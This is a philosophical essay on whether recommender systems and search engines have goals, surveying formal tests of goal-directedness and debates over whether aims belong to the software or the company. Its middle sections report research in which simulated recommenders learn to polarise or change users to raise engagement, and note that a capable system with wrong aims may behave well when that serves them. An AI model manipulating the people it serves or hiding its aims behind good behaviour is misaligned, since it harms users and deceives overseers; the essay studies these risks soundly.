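Suppose Ana's feed has kept her watching every evening for a year. We could say that the feed wants her to keep watching, or that it shows her the videos she is most likely to finish, which is how its engineers designed it. Both descriptions fit the record, and as long as they predict the same videos, the record gives us no reason to choose between them.

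Then Ana takes a job that starts at six in the morning. If she watches past eleven, she is too tired to open the app for the next two days. A feed that wanted her to watch as much as possible, and had enough data to detect this pattern, would show her duller videos late in the evening to get her to go to bed, whereas one that only ranked videos by her chance of finishing them would carry on as before.

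Cases like this raise a problem for the intentional stance, which rests on predictions that succeeded in past circumstances. The fact that the feed has always acted as if it wanted Ana to watch doesn't explain why it should still do so after she changes jobs. A defender can reasonably reply that an ascription succeeds only if it keeps working when things change, but the record alone can't show that a feed meets this standard. We have to know how the feed came to behave as it does, or change its circumstances and see what happens.

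A system is goal-directed to the extent that we can explain its behaviour by an outcome it would still bring about if circumstances changed. Computer scientists have proposed several tests for this.

### Agent or device

In *Algorithmic Intent*, Zack_M_Davis (2020) suggested using "intent" for anything that systematically picks actions whose results rank high by some recognisable standard, whether or not it is conscious. One reader objected that, by this definition, pale people intend to get vitamin D from the sun. Another answered that we should speak of intent only where it lets us describe the behaviour much more briefly than we could by explaining the design or the physics.

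Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had already turned a similar idea into a calculation. They compare two hypotheses about a system. A device follows a rule that links what it has just met to what it does next. An agent has a goal and usually takes the best available step towards it. Each hypothesis gives some probability to the moves that an observer has seen. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

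P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / [P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)].

The agent hypothesis averages over a list of possible goals, so nobody has to guess the goal beforehand. The device hypothesis averages over possible rules in the same way.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The table shows the negative logarithm of the probability each hypothesis gave to the triangle's path. A lower number means a better prediction, and each difference of 1 multiplies the odds in favour of the lower-scoring hypothesis by about 2.7.

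| Path | Device | Agent | Better hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

The straight path favours the agent hypothesis by more than 900 to 1. The clumsy path favours it even more strongly, because the blue balloon was hard to reach and a simple rule would rarely have got there.

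On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. When the agent hypothesis allowed only one goal per path, it scored 92.14, worse than the device hypothesis's 64.49. When the researchers allowed agents to change goals, it scored 30.30, much better than the device hypothesis. The triangle's moves were the same in both calculations, so the result depended on which kinds of agent the observer included.

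A thermostat is a borderline case, since "If it's too cold, start heating" is about as short as "Keep the room near the set temperature." By contrast, a mechanical description of AlphaGo's policy network, the part of the program that proposes moves, is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "It wants to win at Go" takes six words. The goal description suits the network even though it only reacts to the current board and doesn't search ahead. A large recommender is similar in this respect.

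But the calculation leaves out the description a sceptic about recommenders would use. Orseau and colleagues set the design stance aside, so their device is just a table of reactions, and nobody proposes to predict Ana's feed from a table covering every possible viewing history. The serious rival to "It wants her to keep watching" is "It ranks videos by her estimated chance of finishing them," which is nearly as short. Even if the goal description beats the table by a million to one, it may not beat the ranking description.

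*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two further problems. When a system has only a few possible behaviours, any description of them is already short, so attributing a goal to the system can't shorten it much. The calculation also considers only what the system actually did. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water perfectly, but it isn't trying to. Similarly, suppose a feed chooses between videos X and Y every evening and always shows Y. "It is stuck on Y" and "It wants what Y leads to" both predict this perfectly, so an observer who starts out thinking them equally likely will still think so after a hundred evenings.

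### Changing what the actions do

Kenton and colleagues propose that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock in a pipe, by contrast, would stay as it is if the pipe were wider.

The main example is a mouse on a strip of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and one time in four the mouse slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If experimenters move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and give the mouse enough trials to find out, a mouse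 that wants cheese will start going left.

We can give a recommender the same sort of test. Suppose it can show a viewer either video X or video Y today. She clicks X with probability 0.6, and showing X leaves tomorrow's best chance of a click at 0.6. She clicks Y with probability only 0.5, but Y is the first half of a story, and showing it today raises tomorrow's best chance to 0.9.

| Video shown today | Chance of a click today | Best chance tomorrow | Expected clicks over two days |
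|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Y, after the second half is withdrawn | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

A one-step system trained to get a click today shows X. A planner trained to get as many clicks as possible over two days shows Y, the first half of a story. The service then withdraws the second half, so Y no longer helps to get a click tomorrow, and engineers retrain both systems. The one-step system keeps showing X, but the planner switches from Y to X, because X now has the higher expected number of clicks over the two days (1.2, against 1.1 for Y).

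The switch is good evidence that the planner had been showing Y because of Y's effect on the next day. If it had been stuck on Y, it would not have switched. However, an engineer who knew that the planner's objective covered two days would also have predicted the switch, so attributing a goal to the planner adds nothing to a full description of the design, which already contains that goal. The attribution would be more useful to someone outside the company, who sees only which videos come up.

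The experiment also shows that the one-step system was not aiming at tomorrow's clicks. It does not test whether the system has a goal concerning today's clicks, because nobody changed the chances of a click today. To test that, the engineers could give X a title dull enough to lower its chance of a click today to 0.4. After retraining, the one-step system would show Y, because Y's chance of 0.5 would now be higher. It adapts to changes in today's clicks much as the planner adapts to changes in tomorrow's.

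Even that might not be enough. Kenton and colleagues require that a system stop adapting once its choices no longer affect anything, since otherwise it isn't adapting for the sake of the result. Suppose a fault makes the app show random videos whatever the recommender chooses, while people click more and more bread videos that friends send them. A click predictor that learns from all recorded clicks will start choosing bread videos, although its choices no longer change what anyone sees. It fails the requirement because it was following what people click all along. For a reinforcement learner that learns only from what follows its own choices, every choice would now lead to the same clicks on average, so its training would not favour bread videos. The reward theory of desire separated these two systems in the same way.

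Retraining matters a great deal in these tests. An ordinary thermostat connected to a cooler instead of a heater would work as before and make a cold room colder, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known. Kenton and colleagues therefore argue that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but that the thermostat and the process that created it together are. They likewise count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the finished policy. Without retraining, the planner would keep showing Y and get 1.1 clicks per viewer when it could get 1.2. A finished policy could still adapt if it had learned to check whether the second half was available, but it would then be relying on training in which the second half was sometimes missing.

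The same method can distinguish a system's goal from the means it uses to reach it. Suppose Y leads to clicks tomorrow by giving viewers a taste for baking. Then "The feed wants to change my tastes" and "The feed wants clicks" both fit the feed's behavior. If the service removes all its other baking videos, so that the taste no longer leads to clicks, a planner that only wanted clicks will stop responding to Y's effect on tastes, while one that wanted the change in taste for its own sake will keep responding to it.

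Kenton and colleagues used this approach to question a proposed safety measure. Tom Everitt and others had suggested that a recommender would have no incentive to change people's opinions if engineers rewarded it for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks. Kenton and colleagues pointed out that this depends on how engineers build the model. If they build it from past users' clicks, it will reflect how recommendations changed those users. If people began to react differently to recommendations, the model would change, and so would the recommendations. The recommender would then be adapting to the way it influences people, which the measure was meant to prevent.

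Kenton and colleagues prove that their method identifies agents correctly, but the proof assumes that agents always choose the best option and that experimenters can change each part of the situation in ways the agents can learn about. The result also depends on what the experimenters measure. If they recorded viewers' tastes but not clicks, the method would identify changing tastes as the planner's goal, when the planner was only changing them to get clicks.

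### How well a goal predicts

A test that sorts systems into agents and non-agents can't say that one feed is more goal-directed than another. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, offer a measure with degrees. They ask how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. Since a system may pursue a goal badly, they consider every level of success it could have. For each level they take the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so that the prediction assumes as little as possible beyond the goal itself. The score is

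the largest average value of [log P(choice | goal, level of success) − log (1 / number of options)],

added up over the system's decisions. Random behaviour scores 0. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese, when it has two directions to choose from, scores 0.69. If it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction has an average logarithm of −0.50 and a random guess has −0.69, so the score is 0.19.

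We can apply this to the two recommenders if viewers differ. Suppose that for half of them, Y raises the best chance of a click tomorrow to 0.9, as before, while the other half find Y tedious and their best chance falls to 0.5. The planner can use viewers' histories to tell the two groups apart. It shows Y to the first group and X to the second, for whom Y would bring only 1.0 expected clicks over two days. The one-step system shows everybody X.

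| | Score for the goal "clicks today" | Score for the goal "clicks over two days" |
|---|---|---|
| One-step system | 0.69 | 0 |
| Planner | 0 | 0.69 |

The zeros arise because each system makes the better choice for one group and, by the same margin, the worse choice for the other, so the wrong goal predicts no better than chance.

A program simply told to show X to everyone would also score 0.69 for clicks today, because the measure covers only the circumstances in which the system has been operating. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that seeing how behaviour changes in experiments like those of Kenton and colleagues might distinguish true goals from ones that happen to fit. They also note that a system that reliably does as badly as possible gets the same score as one that does as well as possible, unless a minus sign is added for results worse than random.

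The score also depends on which outcome the goal concerns. Any fixed rule gets the highest possible score if the goal can be about the system's own actions, so "It wants to show Ana cooking videos" would be true of every feed that predictably shows her cooking videos. To be informative, the claim has to be about an effect of those actions, such as whether she watches the videos or how her opinions change. MacDermott and colleagues mention someone who suspects a recommender is trying to influence users' preferences but doesn't know in which direction. In that case, their method can search all the goals that concern the chosen outcome and report the highest score.

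In one of their experiments, an agent had to reach a target area on a grid while avoiding a cliff. As the researchers enlarged the target from one square to four, the agent's score for pursuing that goal fell, although it still behaved perfectly. The easier a goal is to achieve, the less achieving it shows that a system was pursuing it. If Ana is so tired after work that almost any video would hold her attention, a whole evening of watching is weak evidence that the recommender was trying to keep her watching.

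MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, its score for tomorrow must be at least as high as its score for next week. Someone who suspects that a feed is working towards getting Ana to renew her subscription in the spring can therefore look for signs of this in how the feed affects her tomorrow, provided they measure everything tomorrow through which the feed could influence the renewal. Finding such signs wouldn't show that tomorrow's effects were the feed's final aim, because a reliable means to a goal can score as highly as the goal itself.

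### Newer tests and doubts about testing

Several newer tests deal with language models, which researchers can simply give a task. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares how well a model does with how well it could have done if it had used its abilities fully:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

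Suppose random videos would hold viewers for 20 minutes, and the best use of a feed's estimates would hold them for 50. If the feed actually held them for 44, it would score 24/30, or 0.8, by this measure. The score shows how fully a system uses its estimates for a task that somebody has named, but it doesn't identify the system's task. If advertising income rises in proportion to viewing time, the feed will also score 0.8 for advertising income.

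*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) presents a method for assessing a single incident after it has happened. For example, a feed might have shown Ana a frightening news report just as she was about to close the app. The method calculates how far the system's choices favoured the suspected outcome. A high value counts as evidence of intentional behaviour, and a low value counts as evidence against it. If the value is in between, the result is inconclusive, so the researchers generate similar situations that didn't occur, such as one in which Ana showed no sign of leaving, and average the results.

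The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a different approach, Chiappetta and Mahari's proposed Functional Intentionality Test, which draws on American court cases and philosophical writing about intent. The test covers purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. To assess purpose, evaluators check whether a system keeps to a goal when its situation is ambiguous or when somebody tries to divert it. The lowest level is for purely reactive systems that represent no goal. A plain click predictor would probably belong there, but so might AlphaGo's policy network, which Orseau and colleagues thought was best described as wanting to win. The two approaches differ on whether a system must represent a goal internally or only behave in a way that a goal would explain.

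*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of a system's aims as the system becomes more capable, because a system with the wrong aims may behave well when that happens to serve them. This is a practical reason to examine a system's internal workings. For a recommender, evidence from inside might include an estimate of whether the viewer will come back tomorrow, if that estimate changes which video the system puts first.

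Other researchers doubt that there is a definite goal to find in either a system's behaviour or its internal mechanisms. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises the definition that MacDermott and colleagues use, finds that it is also hard to identify where goals begin by testing internal mechanisms, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) starts from the idea that there are generally many ways to interpret the same system as an agent, and questions whether agents can be distinguished from non-agents even in principle. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues, without formal proof, that whether something is an agent depends on the observer's choice of reference frame.

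Kenton and colleagues had already accepted part of this, since what their method finds depends on which variables the experimenters include. But a result can depend on that choice and still be objective. A woman walking towards the back of a moving train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, and we can measure both. In the two-day example, the planner adapts if we take tomorrow's clicks as the outcome and count retraining as part of the system, but not if we look only at the finished policy. People can still disagree about whether "the feed" refers to the system with retraining or to the finished policy alone, and no experiment will settle that.

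### Recommenders that change their viewers

The planner's goal was unsurprising because its engineers had built it in. The intentional stance is more useful if a system comes to pursue a goal that its engineers tried to leave out. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) looked for such cases.

A recommender that engineers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks can improve by learning more about its users or by changing them, for example by driving away the people who are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive to change users is present if changing them would improve the system's performance. The incentive is revealed if the system would learn to act on it given unlimited training, and hidden otherwise. The system pursues the incentive if it does what the incentive rewards. In the two-day example, the incentive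 to show Y to improve tomorrow's results is hidden for the one-step system and revealed for the planner.

They built simple environments to find out which training methods reveal such incentives. In one, a program has to predict two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each, ignoring later rounds, is zero. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one of the numbers, the other stops varying on the next round and becomes easy to predict. This strategy adds about 0.25 to the average squared error on the first number and removes the whole variance of the second, so it lowers the total error whenever that variance is above 0.25. Ordinary training corrects each prediction without regard to the next round, and programs trained this way did not learn the strategy.

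Programs often cheated when the researchers added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program side by side, compares them at intervals, and replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. These comparisons reflect benefits that arrive after several rounds, which ordinary training ignores.

The one-step recommender shows how this could happen. Suppose that engineers run twenty copies, four of which show Y. After two days, the copies that show Y have averaged 1.4 clicks per viewer and the rest have averaged 1.2, so the engineers replace four of the rest with copies of those that show Y. If they replace four after every comparison, then, leaving aside luck and any further training, eight copies show Y after the first comparison and all twenty do after the fourth. Nobody trained any of the copies to increase the next day's clicks. But if the service had withdrawn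 the second half of the story at the start, the copies that showed X would have averaged more clicks, 1.2 to 1.1, and would have been the ones copied. The copies and the replacement process together therefore adapt to Y's effect on the next day's clicks, as the planner did.

Someone who thought the system wanted clicks tomorrow would have predicted the result correctly, but someone who knew only how each copy learned would have expected something else. An engineer whose description of the design included the comparisons between copies could also have predicted the result, without mentioning goals. Real services make such comparisons when they test several versions and keep the one with the best results, as YouTube does with the rewards that its Gemini agents write.

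Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Population-based training made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further, and it changed the mix of users more for the same level of performance. The researchers tried to prevent this by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that it would not benefit later from changing one group of users. This worked in the simple environments but not well in the news simulation.

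Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied recommenders that explicitly optimize for long-run engagement. In their example, two students, Alice and Bob, each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because he saw his friends in the photographs. The recommender has identical records for both, but an article about national politics is more likely to appeal to Alice. People's interests therefore affect their clicks without appearing in the data, and recommendations can in turn change those interests. A system might learn to exploit this influence without containing anything that represents a person's opinions.

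To see whether one would, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated users reading political content and trained a recommender on them by Q-learning. This method estimates the value of an action as

reward now + γ × (the best estimated value afterwards),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts. In the two-day example Y is worth 0.5 + 0.9γ and X is worth 0.6 + 0.6γ, so a Q-learner that has learned these values will show Y whenever γ is above one third. In the political simulation, the recommender consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations, because it could then do better with later ones that matched their new views.

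On Kenton and colleagues' account, this recommender more likely wants clicks, and polarises people to get them, than wants polarisation for its own sake. Whether polarisation is only a means depends on what the recommender would learn to do if polarised users were no longer easier to please. Kasirzadeh and Evans report that Micah Carroll and others responded to the same danger in 2022 by revising the objective, which makes sense if the objective produces the behaviour.

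These simulations show what an objective can reward, but not what deployed systems do, because the researchers built in the assumption that users would change. Krueger and colleagues stress that they put the drift into their news simulation themselves and were studying how much a training method could add to it. Kasirzadeh and Evans modelled a known cause of opinion change, but on a far smaller scale than a real service. Real viewers may be harder to influence than simulated ones, or their reactions may be too hard for a recommender to learn. In either case, the objective could reward changing users, but no system would pursue that change.

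### What evidence from live services can show

Companies already run experiments on real viewers, but mostly to find out which version of a recommender works better. For example, one correction Chen and colleagues made to YouTube's REINFORCE recommender raised viewing time. The system may have found more videos that people already liked, or it may have made people easier to please. Either would increase viewing time, so the trial's result doesn't show which happened.

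Outside researchers can audit a service by comparing its ranked feed with a chronological feed drawn from the same posts. Suppose angry posts make up 30 per cent of the ranked feed and 20 per cent of the chronological one. If the comparison was careful, it shows that the ranking causes people to see more anger, but not that the system pursues anger or anything that anger leads to. The model may rank posts by the chance of a reply, and angry posts may happen to get a lot of replies. Or it may have learned that people who are angry tonight come back tomorrow to continue the argument. Asking users whether they liked the posts wouldn't distinguish between these explanations, since they might dislike the posts in either case.

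The two accounts differ about what would happen if anger stopped bringing people back but still drew replies. After retraining, a system that ranked posts by the chance of a reply would show as much anger as before, and one that wanted return visits would show less. The company could test this on a simulated or restricted service, but outsiders normally can't retrain the model. MacDermott and colleagues' measure also can't be calculated from observation alone, because it requires trying out other policies.

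Suppose, however, that Ana cancels her subscription and it ends at midnight. On her last evening, Y is worth 0.5 clicks and X is worth 0.6, because any effect Y would have had on the next day's clicks no longer counts. A planner that has data on her cancellation, and has learned from many others like it, will show her X while still showing Y to everyone else. The one-step system will show X to all of them. Researchers could open pairs of accounts with the same viewing history, cancel one account in each pair, and compare what the two accounts are shown on the last evening.

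If the feed recommends different videos to viewers who will return tomorrow than to viewers who won't, that is some evidence that it pursues a goal. But an ordinary click predictor might do the same if it had learned that people who are leaving don't start two-part stories. The company could rule that out by checking the feed's own estimates of how likely each video is to be clicked. If the feed passes over the video most likely to get a click today only when the viewer will be back tomorrow, it is choosing videos for their effect on tomorrow's viewing.

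## Whether the aims belong to the company

Suppose researchers ran the experiment with cancelled accounts and found that a feed chooses videos for their effect on tomorrow's viewing. Someone could accept this result and still deny that the feed wants anything. The company earns money when Ana comes back, so its engineers built a program that gets her to come back. On this view, saying "The feed wants me to keep watching" is like saying of a gas bill, "This letter wants me to pay by Friday," which everyone understands to mean that the gas company wants the money.

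This view lets people keep saying "Google wants" without crediting software with a mind. But a company has no brain either, and it feels nothing when a product fails. If those are good reasons to deny that a search engine wants anything, they seem to be equally good reasons to deny that the company does.

### Hobbes's artificial man

Runciman's view of companies as unthinking machines goes back to Thomas Hobbes, who in 1651 described the state as an artificial man with moving parts like those of a watch. As Runciman reads him, Hobbes gave the state enormous strength but no intelligence. Hobbes thought groups were usually stupider than the people in them, and he wanted a mechanism that would keep working even with a fool in charge. He called the state a person because it acts. The word comes from *persona*, a mask, and an audience can attribute words and actions to a mask whether or not it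 can think.

Hobbes was also afraid of corporations, which Runciman calls another species of robot in the excerpt that The Economist printed. Runciman says there that Hobbes's state has only the thoughts its human parts give it, and that corporations have no conscience because they have no soul.

This makes it harder for Runciman to say that a search engine is indifferent to what people search for but the company behind it is not. If caring takes a conscience, neither of them cares. But he could point out that a company has human parts and a ranking model does not. An engineer upset by bad results can argue for a change, and if she succeeds, her concern affects what the company does. The company would then care about searches only through its people, just as Hobbes's state thinks through its people. This is an inference from Runciman's account.

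Runciman is also wary of saying that groups have minds, because people have used the idea to silence individuals by telling them that the group thinks otherwise. Yet he finds it hard to explain what companies do entirely in terms of what their members think and do, and he leaves open whether the additional element is a mind, a will or just "a big, clunking fist".

### When a company disagrees with everyone in it

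A simpler reading is that "Google wants higher profits" just means that its managers want them. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in their 2011 book on group agents that this can't be right in general, because when a group votes on logically linked questions, the majority's answers can contradict one another even if each member's answers are consistent.

Suppose the three directors of a video service have to decide whether to promote loud videos. They agree that they should if and only if two things are true: loud videos keep people watching, and longer viewing is good for the business.

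| | Loud videos keep people watching | Longer watching is good for the business | Promote loud videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Director 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each director's answers are consistent, the board has, by majority vote, accepted both conditions and rejected what follows from them. To have a coherent policy, it has to depart from the majority view on at least one question. It might vote only on the two conditions and accept whatever follows, in which case the company will promote loud videos even though most of its directors oppose doing so.

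A company can even adopt a policy that all its directors reject. If the policy depends on three conditions and each of three directors rejects a different one, every condition passes by two votes to one, and the company adopts the policy.

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, describes the general result behind such examples. A group's views can depend entirely on its members' views, but a rational group's view on a question can't always depend only on what its members think about that question. A company can therefore have an aim that none of its managers has, even though the aim comes entirely from its people and their procedures.

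List has another reason to take such aims literally. Economists explain prices by treating a firm as an agent that maximizes profit, and he thinks a firm may fit this description better than any human does. If social scientists can't explain an organization's behaviour without ascribing agency to it, he argues, we have a provisional reason to believe that it is an agent. This can apply to a company even if its staff disagree bitterly about its direction, but not to pedestrians who happen to be on the same street, or to workers on strike, who share an aim but remain separate agents.

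The argument resembles Dennett's, but List treats successful interpretation only as evidence of agency. For him, being an agent means having the right sort of states and acting on them. A company with no such states would not be an agent, however well the intentional stance predicted its behavior.

### The same conditions for a ranking model

According to List, an agent must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on its surroundings based on both.

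Something does not have to be alive to meet these conditions, and List suggests that we can even regard companies as artificial intelligence that runs on social rather than electronic hardware. We can therefore apply his conditions to both Ana's feed and the company that owns it.

| Condition | Ranking model | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Represents how things are | Estimates of how Ana will respond to each video | Sales figures, research findings, positions the board has adopted |
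| Represents how things should be | Weights on the possible responses | Targets, and the business measures that decide which version of the feed to keep |
| Acts on both | Puts videos in order | Changes the feed, hires staff, buys rivals, borrows money |

The company meets every condition more fully than the ranking model does. It can notice that a target is causing trouble and drop it, and it has many ways to get what it wants. The model can only reorder a list, and its weights stay the same until somebody changes them. List himself says that some of the weaker AI systems may be best viewed as advanced tools. But the model meets each condition in at least a rudimentary way, so the two seem to differ only in degree.

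List rejects an argument open to someone who thinks that only the company has aims, namely that people designed the ranking model, so its apparent aims are really theirs. He compares designers to parents, who do a great deal to make their children who they are, though a grown woman's decisions are still her own. He adds that designers are less closely connected to their software than members are to a group. A company's attitudes depend on its members' attitudes at the time, whereas designers merely cause a program to be the way it is. If tonight everyone who built the feed lost interest in viewing time, Ana would see the same videos tomorrow unless somebody changed the program.

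The view is also hard to apply to "Google thinks I meant Paris, Texas." Nobody at Google has an opinion about what this man meant. If the company has a belief about him, it is much as a bank believes that a customer has £40 in her account. The bank relies on its records, and no clerk needs to have looked at hers. Similarly, Google's belief about the man would be stored in the ranking model. So if the company and not the program thinks he meant Texas, the company does some of its thinking with the program.

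*Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, a conference held by the Institute for Ethics in AI at Oxford in July 2025, considered whether AI systems could be members of group agents, such as companies. A ranking model can store a company's beliefs without being a member, just as the bank's records do. But the more decisions a company leaves to its software, the more the software's states help determine what the company believes and wants.

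### Recommenders as traps

Social scientists have reached a version of the company view through fieldwork with the people who build recommenders. In *Captivating algorithms*, the anthropologist Nick Seaver (2018) found that developers in the United States tended to describe the purpose of their systems as "hooking" people, meaning getting them to use a service often or for a long time. He compares the systems to animal traps. In a talk of the same name, Seaver (2015) proposed using anthropologists' methods of "reading" traps to understand how a recommender positions its makers as predators and its users as prey.

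Someone who finds a snare, a loop of wire set at the height of a rabbit's head across a path rabbits use, can tell what the hunter was after and what he knew about rabbits. The snare has no desires of its own, but it keeps serving the hunter's aim while he sleeps.

According to Real Life's *the sea was not a mask*, Seaver argues that traps make coercion look like persuasion, because nobody pushes the animal in. The trap is designed so that the animal chooses to enter. Similarly, nobody makes Ana watch the next video. It starts by itself, and she chooses not to stop it.

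The comparison with a snare supports the company view by showing how a thing can embody an aim that only its maker has. It works best for features designed by hand, such as autoplay. It works less well for a recommender trained by reinforcement learning, which is more like a snare that moves each week to the path where it has caught the most rabbits. The hunter's aim explains why he made a snare that moves this way, but to explain why it is on a particular path tonight, we also need to know what it caught before, which the hunter may not know.

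In *Algorithmically recognizable*, the communication scholar Tarleton Gillespie (2017) warns against explaining too much by "the algorithm", as if it were a single object separate from the people and institutions that run it. By one industry count, Google makes 500 to 600 small changes to its search engine every year. It also tests new versions on thousands of users without their knowledge, so at any moment different people are using different versions. Gillespie doubts that we can speak of a single search engine. Website owners play an active part too, by designing their sites to suit what they believe Google rewards.

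In *But seriously*, Toscano (2022) goes further and describes an algorithm as a cultural practice that connects people's mental states with procedures and technology. These mental states need not belong to any one person. On this view, an aim belongs to a practice that includes engineers, users and machines, so we shouldn't expect it to belong to either the company or the program. This fairly describes how a ranking comes about. But if Ana wants to change her feed, it helps to know whether the staff would have to change their minds, the engineers would have to retrain the model, or she would just have to watch something else.

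### An effect that nobody intended

If all the aims belong to the company, what the company wants should explain what a ranking does. A good test is a case where a system did something that, as far as anyone can tell, nobody at the company intended.

In 2003 the US senator Rick Santorum compared homosexuality to incest. In response, the sex columnist Dan Savage asked his readers to invent a sexual meaning for the word "santorum", received more than 3,000 suggestions, and put the winning definition on a website. For most of the next decade, the site was Google's top result for the senator's name. In September 2011, while seeking the Republican nomination for president, Santorum asked Google to remove it. Google refused, saying that its results reflect what is on the web. In late February 2012, the site suddenly dropped off the first page of results.

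Gillespie reports that Google had just announced 40 changes to its search engine, more than in any previous update. A Google representative told the journalist Danny Sullivan that the site had dropped because of a change to SafeSearch, the company's filter for sexual material. Others suspected a new method of identifying official pages or an anti-spam update. Gillespie thinks it unlikely that Google demoted the site deliberately, and he says that even its engineers may not have known why it fell.

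Suppose SafeSearch was responsible. The company wanted to keep pornography out of the results for ordinary words. This aim explains why the filter existed, and the way the filter classified pages explains why it caught Savage's. Neither explanation involves an aim of protecting Santorum. If the company or the program had had that aim, it would presumably have acted against other pages with the same definition. But at first the new top result was an entry in Urban Dictionary, an online slang dictionary, that repeated Savage's definition word for word.

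Nobody's aim explains why the change helped Santorum. That was a side effect, just as gravel laid to stop weeds may also keep a neighbour's cat away. This is consistent with the view that the aims belong to the company, since people's actions often have unintended effects.

Gillespie adds that the changes were not politically neutral, even though there was no plan behind them. They relied on assumptions about where sexual material belongs and how much weight official sources deserve. Google could instead have favoured unofficial pages, because their authors have fewer other ways of being heard. These assumptions can belong to the company even if nobody there was thinking about Santorum.

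The case is harder when a system keeps pursuing something the company doesn't want. The feed described earlier, for example, was rewarded for shares even though pursuing them made viewers less satisfied.

If people stop sharing angry videos and start sharing quizzes, the feed will show quizzes after retraining. To explain that change, we have to mention shares, which the company values only as a means to something else. The company's own aim explains why it chose shares as the reward. A defender of the company view could say that the feed is a failed attempt to get what the company wants, like an arrow that misses its target. But an arrow that has missed doesn't adjust its flight towards whatever it is about to hit, the way the feed adjusts to what people share.

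The defender's best reply is to compare the feed to a guided missile with the wrong coordinates. The missile also corrects its course towards a place where nobody wanted it to go, and few people think it wants to get there. This reply may well be right, but a defender who gives it accepts that the program has a target different from the company's, and denies only that having a target is enough for desire. That denial has to be supported by an argument about the program itself, such as Searle's about consciousness or Boden's about needs, rather than by what the company wants.

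### Whose judgement a ranking expresses

We can also ask whose opinion a search ranking is. The legal scholar James Grimmelmann, whose work Gillespie summarizes, found two camps in debates about when search companies should be liable for their results. One camp treats a search engine as a neutral conduit for what is on the web, so that the ranking is hardly anyone's opinion. The other treats it as an editor that chooses what to show. Grimmelmann thought both camps had forgotten the user, and that a search engine is more like an adviser who suggests what is relevant to the user's question.

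In December 2016, Google's top result for "did the Holocaust happen?" was a page from the neo-Nazi group Stormfront saying that it didn't. Phillips-Brown (2024) recounts in *Algorithmic neutrality* that a Google spokesperson said the company did not endorse the views of hate sites that appeared in its results, because algorithms calculate a page's relevance from hundreds of factors. This is convincing as a denial that Google shared Stormfront's view of the Holocaust, since a librarian can hand a reader a book full of lies without believing any of them. But the librarian has still judged that the reader should see the book, and somebody is answerable for that judgement.

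In 2017, the European Union fined Google €2.42 billion for ranking its own shopping service above rivals that deserved higher places. We don't have to decide whether a company's software wants anything to hold the company responsible in this way. List reports a referee's suggestion that a company could be liable for what its software does, much as an employer is liable for an employee, if the software acts unreasonably while advancing the company's purposes. The software wouldn't have to understand moral reasons.

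Christian List worries that companies will escape blame by saying that "the algorithm did it". He proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can bear responsibility themselves or somebody takes it on for them. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring AI to be moral is too demanding, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check the quality of AI.

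In the shopping case, a financial interest overrode relevance, which Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told Congress was the company's "true north". Phillips-Brown argues that even a company with no such interest could not simply rank pages by relevance, because relevance has several dimensions and there is often no correct way to weigh them against each other. For example, a search for "hurricane" might find two pages. One explains in detail how hurricanes form and describes an obscure storm. The other explains this only briefly but covers Hurricane Katrina, which far more people want to read about. Each page is more relevant than the other in one respect.

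Suppose the first page scores 0.9 for how much it says about the topic and 0.2 for popularity, while the second scores 0.5 and 0.8. If the two scores count equally, the second page ranks higher, by 0.65 to 0.55. If the topic score gets 70 per cent of the weight, the first page ranks higher, by 0.69 to 0.59. The order changes at 60 per cent. The engineers can't work out which weighting to use from the aim of giving relevant results alone, so the choice has to depend on something else.

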